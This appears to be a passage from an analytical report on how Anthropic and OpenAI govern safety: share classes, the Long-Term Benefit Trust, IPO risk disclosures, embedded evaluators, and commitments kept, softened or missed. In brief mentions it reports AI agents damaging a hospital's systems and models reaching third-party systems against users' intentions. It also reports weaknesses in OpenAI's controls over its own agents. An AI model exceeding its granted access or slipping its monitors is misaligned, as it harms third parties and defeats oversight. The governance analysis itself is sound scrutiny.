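Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to build safety into their governance. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Delaware law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its public purpose.

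Those affected people include third parties, so directors may accept the cost of a safety measure for the sake of outsiders without having to show that stockholders will eventually profit from it. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company generally do have to show this. The law does not specify how much weight directors must give outsiders' interests. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that no sensible person would approve.

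Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,100 shares. A hospital whose computers an AI agent has damaged can sue for negligence, but not over how the directors balanced its interests.

The purpose also leaves directors a lot of freedom. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's charter first referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and later to humanity's long-term benefit. Either version could justify releasing a model early to help patients or holding it back to protect hospitals.

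### The Trust and the founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its purpose. It is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it chooses most of the board. The company has five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
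| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | No |

Public investors can neither vote out Anthropic's leaders for making sacrifices for safety nor force them to make any. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven continuing founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four can decide. The founders also own Class A shares. Dario Amodei's roughly 245 million, including some options, were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, which gives him a large personal interest in Anthropic's commercial success.

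The Trust cannot order a delay itself, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot dismiss Amodei directly either. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, employees could decide a dispute in which the Trust wanted an expensive delay and the founders did not. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most influence would have given up some of their own gains, but a fall in the share price would still leave less money for the causes they support.

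Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a competent governance body rather than an AI safety body. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. They may be good at supervising a large company, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model was dangerous.

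### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurt near-term shareholder value. It did not tie the warning to a specific danger or promise any specific delay.

Anthropic is under commercial pressure to keep releasing models. In the September draft, it said new models drive customer use and revenue, and it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz reports that the October prospectus presents using AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. Amodei wants the industry to slow down this same development. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers do not,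 but wants the remaining pacing steps to apply across the industry.

Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later and had to explain how the release fitted with the essay. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic replied that the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, which current safeguards could not handle. On that reading, the release was consistent with the essay, but the essay had not yet required Anthropic to give anything up.

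Anthropic was more forthcoming about harm to others. It warned investors that its models might gain access to third-party systems against a user's intentions (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

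Despite these warnings, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The claim about danger is debatable. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking a listing, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, covered its risks in only 38 pages. But Anthropic's language may still be mild, given that its chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

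Mowshowitz's point about safety costs is stronger. A long list of dangers helps protect Anthropic from investors who might later accuse it of hiding them, but it does not commit the company to spending anything. The September draft described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and gave no figure for it. Elsewhere, Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. The cautious wording could also be innocent, since stockholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. A company that expected to make expensive sacrifices would need to warn investors about them, but would have reason not to promise any it might not make.

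Investors still paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares first traded on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the sale price, but later lost some of that gain. Anthropic can afford a pause because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year. But it must pay for much of its contracted computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, so a pause would leave it with large bills and less to sell.

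### OpenAI's structure

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, on safety and security questions. A safety committee of the foundation can also stop a release.

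The foundation is not very independent, however. When the arrangement began, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. And the committee's power to stop releases did not prevent OpenAI from testing an unreleased model without its monitors in July 2026.

OpenAI's history also shows how hard it can be to use formal powers against a popular chief executive. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was not simply about safety, but Anthropic's Trust could face the same problem if it tried to force a delay that most employees opposed.

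### Who is checking?

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September would work inside the companies permanently. That matters because much of the danger arises before release. An evaluator who saw only finished products would not have examined the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic had evaluators in place by November, though with less access than it had promised, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's closest known equivalent is a pilot review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against its own agents and had not verified the fixes when training resumed in October.

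Embedded evaluators raise the chance of discovering a breach, which is $q$ in the earlier formula. That helps outsiders only if the evaluators can publish what they find or take it to someone with the power to act. A developer that hires its own evaluators can also replace them, which would be harder if a statute required the audit. A useful next step would be for OpenAI to let METR and Redwood test the repairs and publish the results before it restarts work it has stopped for safety reasons.

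### Promises kept, softened and missed

Some commitments have held when they were burdensome. OpenAI's framework contributed to the delay of Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy required.

Anthropic also softened a promise as part of the same release. In 2023, it had said it would define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had dropped part of this commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but those thresholds lacked the detailed warning tests in the original promise. The change appeared in a marked-up document on Anthropic's website but not in the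 main list of changes.

Anthropic kept a more expensive commitment in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could drive customers away even if it won in court. The refusal mainly protected people who might never buy its products. The government sponsors the White House accord, but its response to Anthropic showed that it will sometimes punish a developer for keeping a restriction.

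OpenAI missed one of the clearest commitments. In July 2023, it promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The promise specified an amount, but outsiders could not check how much computing power the team received until people with inside knowledge talked to a journalist.

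In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Such a pause could have been a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI's delay of Astra, since nobody could say how long it would last. The developers have accepted delays of weeks more readily than promises that could leave them behind the leading companies. The Pentagon dispute is the main exception, though Anthropic could still sell to almost everybody else.

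Independent assessments from 2025 gave AI companies low scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the companies' frameworks between 8% and 35%, and most of the frameworks did not specify a capability at which the company would pause development. No company received more than a C+ overall in either of the two sets of grades the Future of Life Institute published that year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study of an earlier set of promises, gave 16 companies an average score of just over 50%. They did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%.

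The study scored only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest. None of the scores covers the summer of 2026. They are better evidence of weak or unverifiable promises than of how a company will behave when a pause becomes expensive.

### Have investors, staff or publicity raised the price of a breach?

Investors have so far done little to penalize companies for breaking promises. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February and completed the largest share sale on record in November. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Demand was strong anyway, though there is no way to know what investors would have paid if Anthropic were an ordinary company. AI shares fell sharply in September after Amodei called for a slowdown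 and rivals agreed, which suggests that investors saw slower progress as a loss.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI therefore had no public share price to protect when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though it still faces some financial pressure because it needs private investors.

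Employees may have had more influence. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days later. The resignation made the issue harder for Anthropic to ignore, though the timing does not establish that it influenced Amodei. Listing the company may weaken this pressure, because an expensive pause could reduce the value of shares that employees cannot yet sell. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, but most existing holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days.

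Publicity has worked best after visible harm. OpenAI paused training after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and X restricted Grok after the altered photographs had spread. A missed computing budget or a deleted definition is much less visible, and outsiders learned of those two only because somebody talked or compared old documents. Developers could make weakened commitments easier to notice by publishing each change separately before it takes effect, with the reason and the expected effect on third parties.
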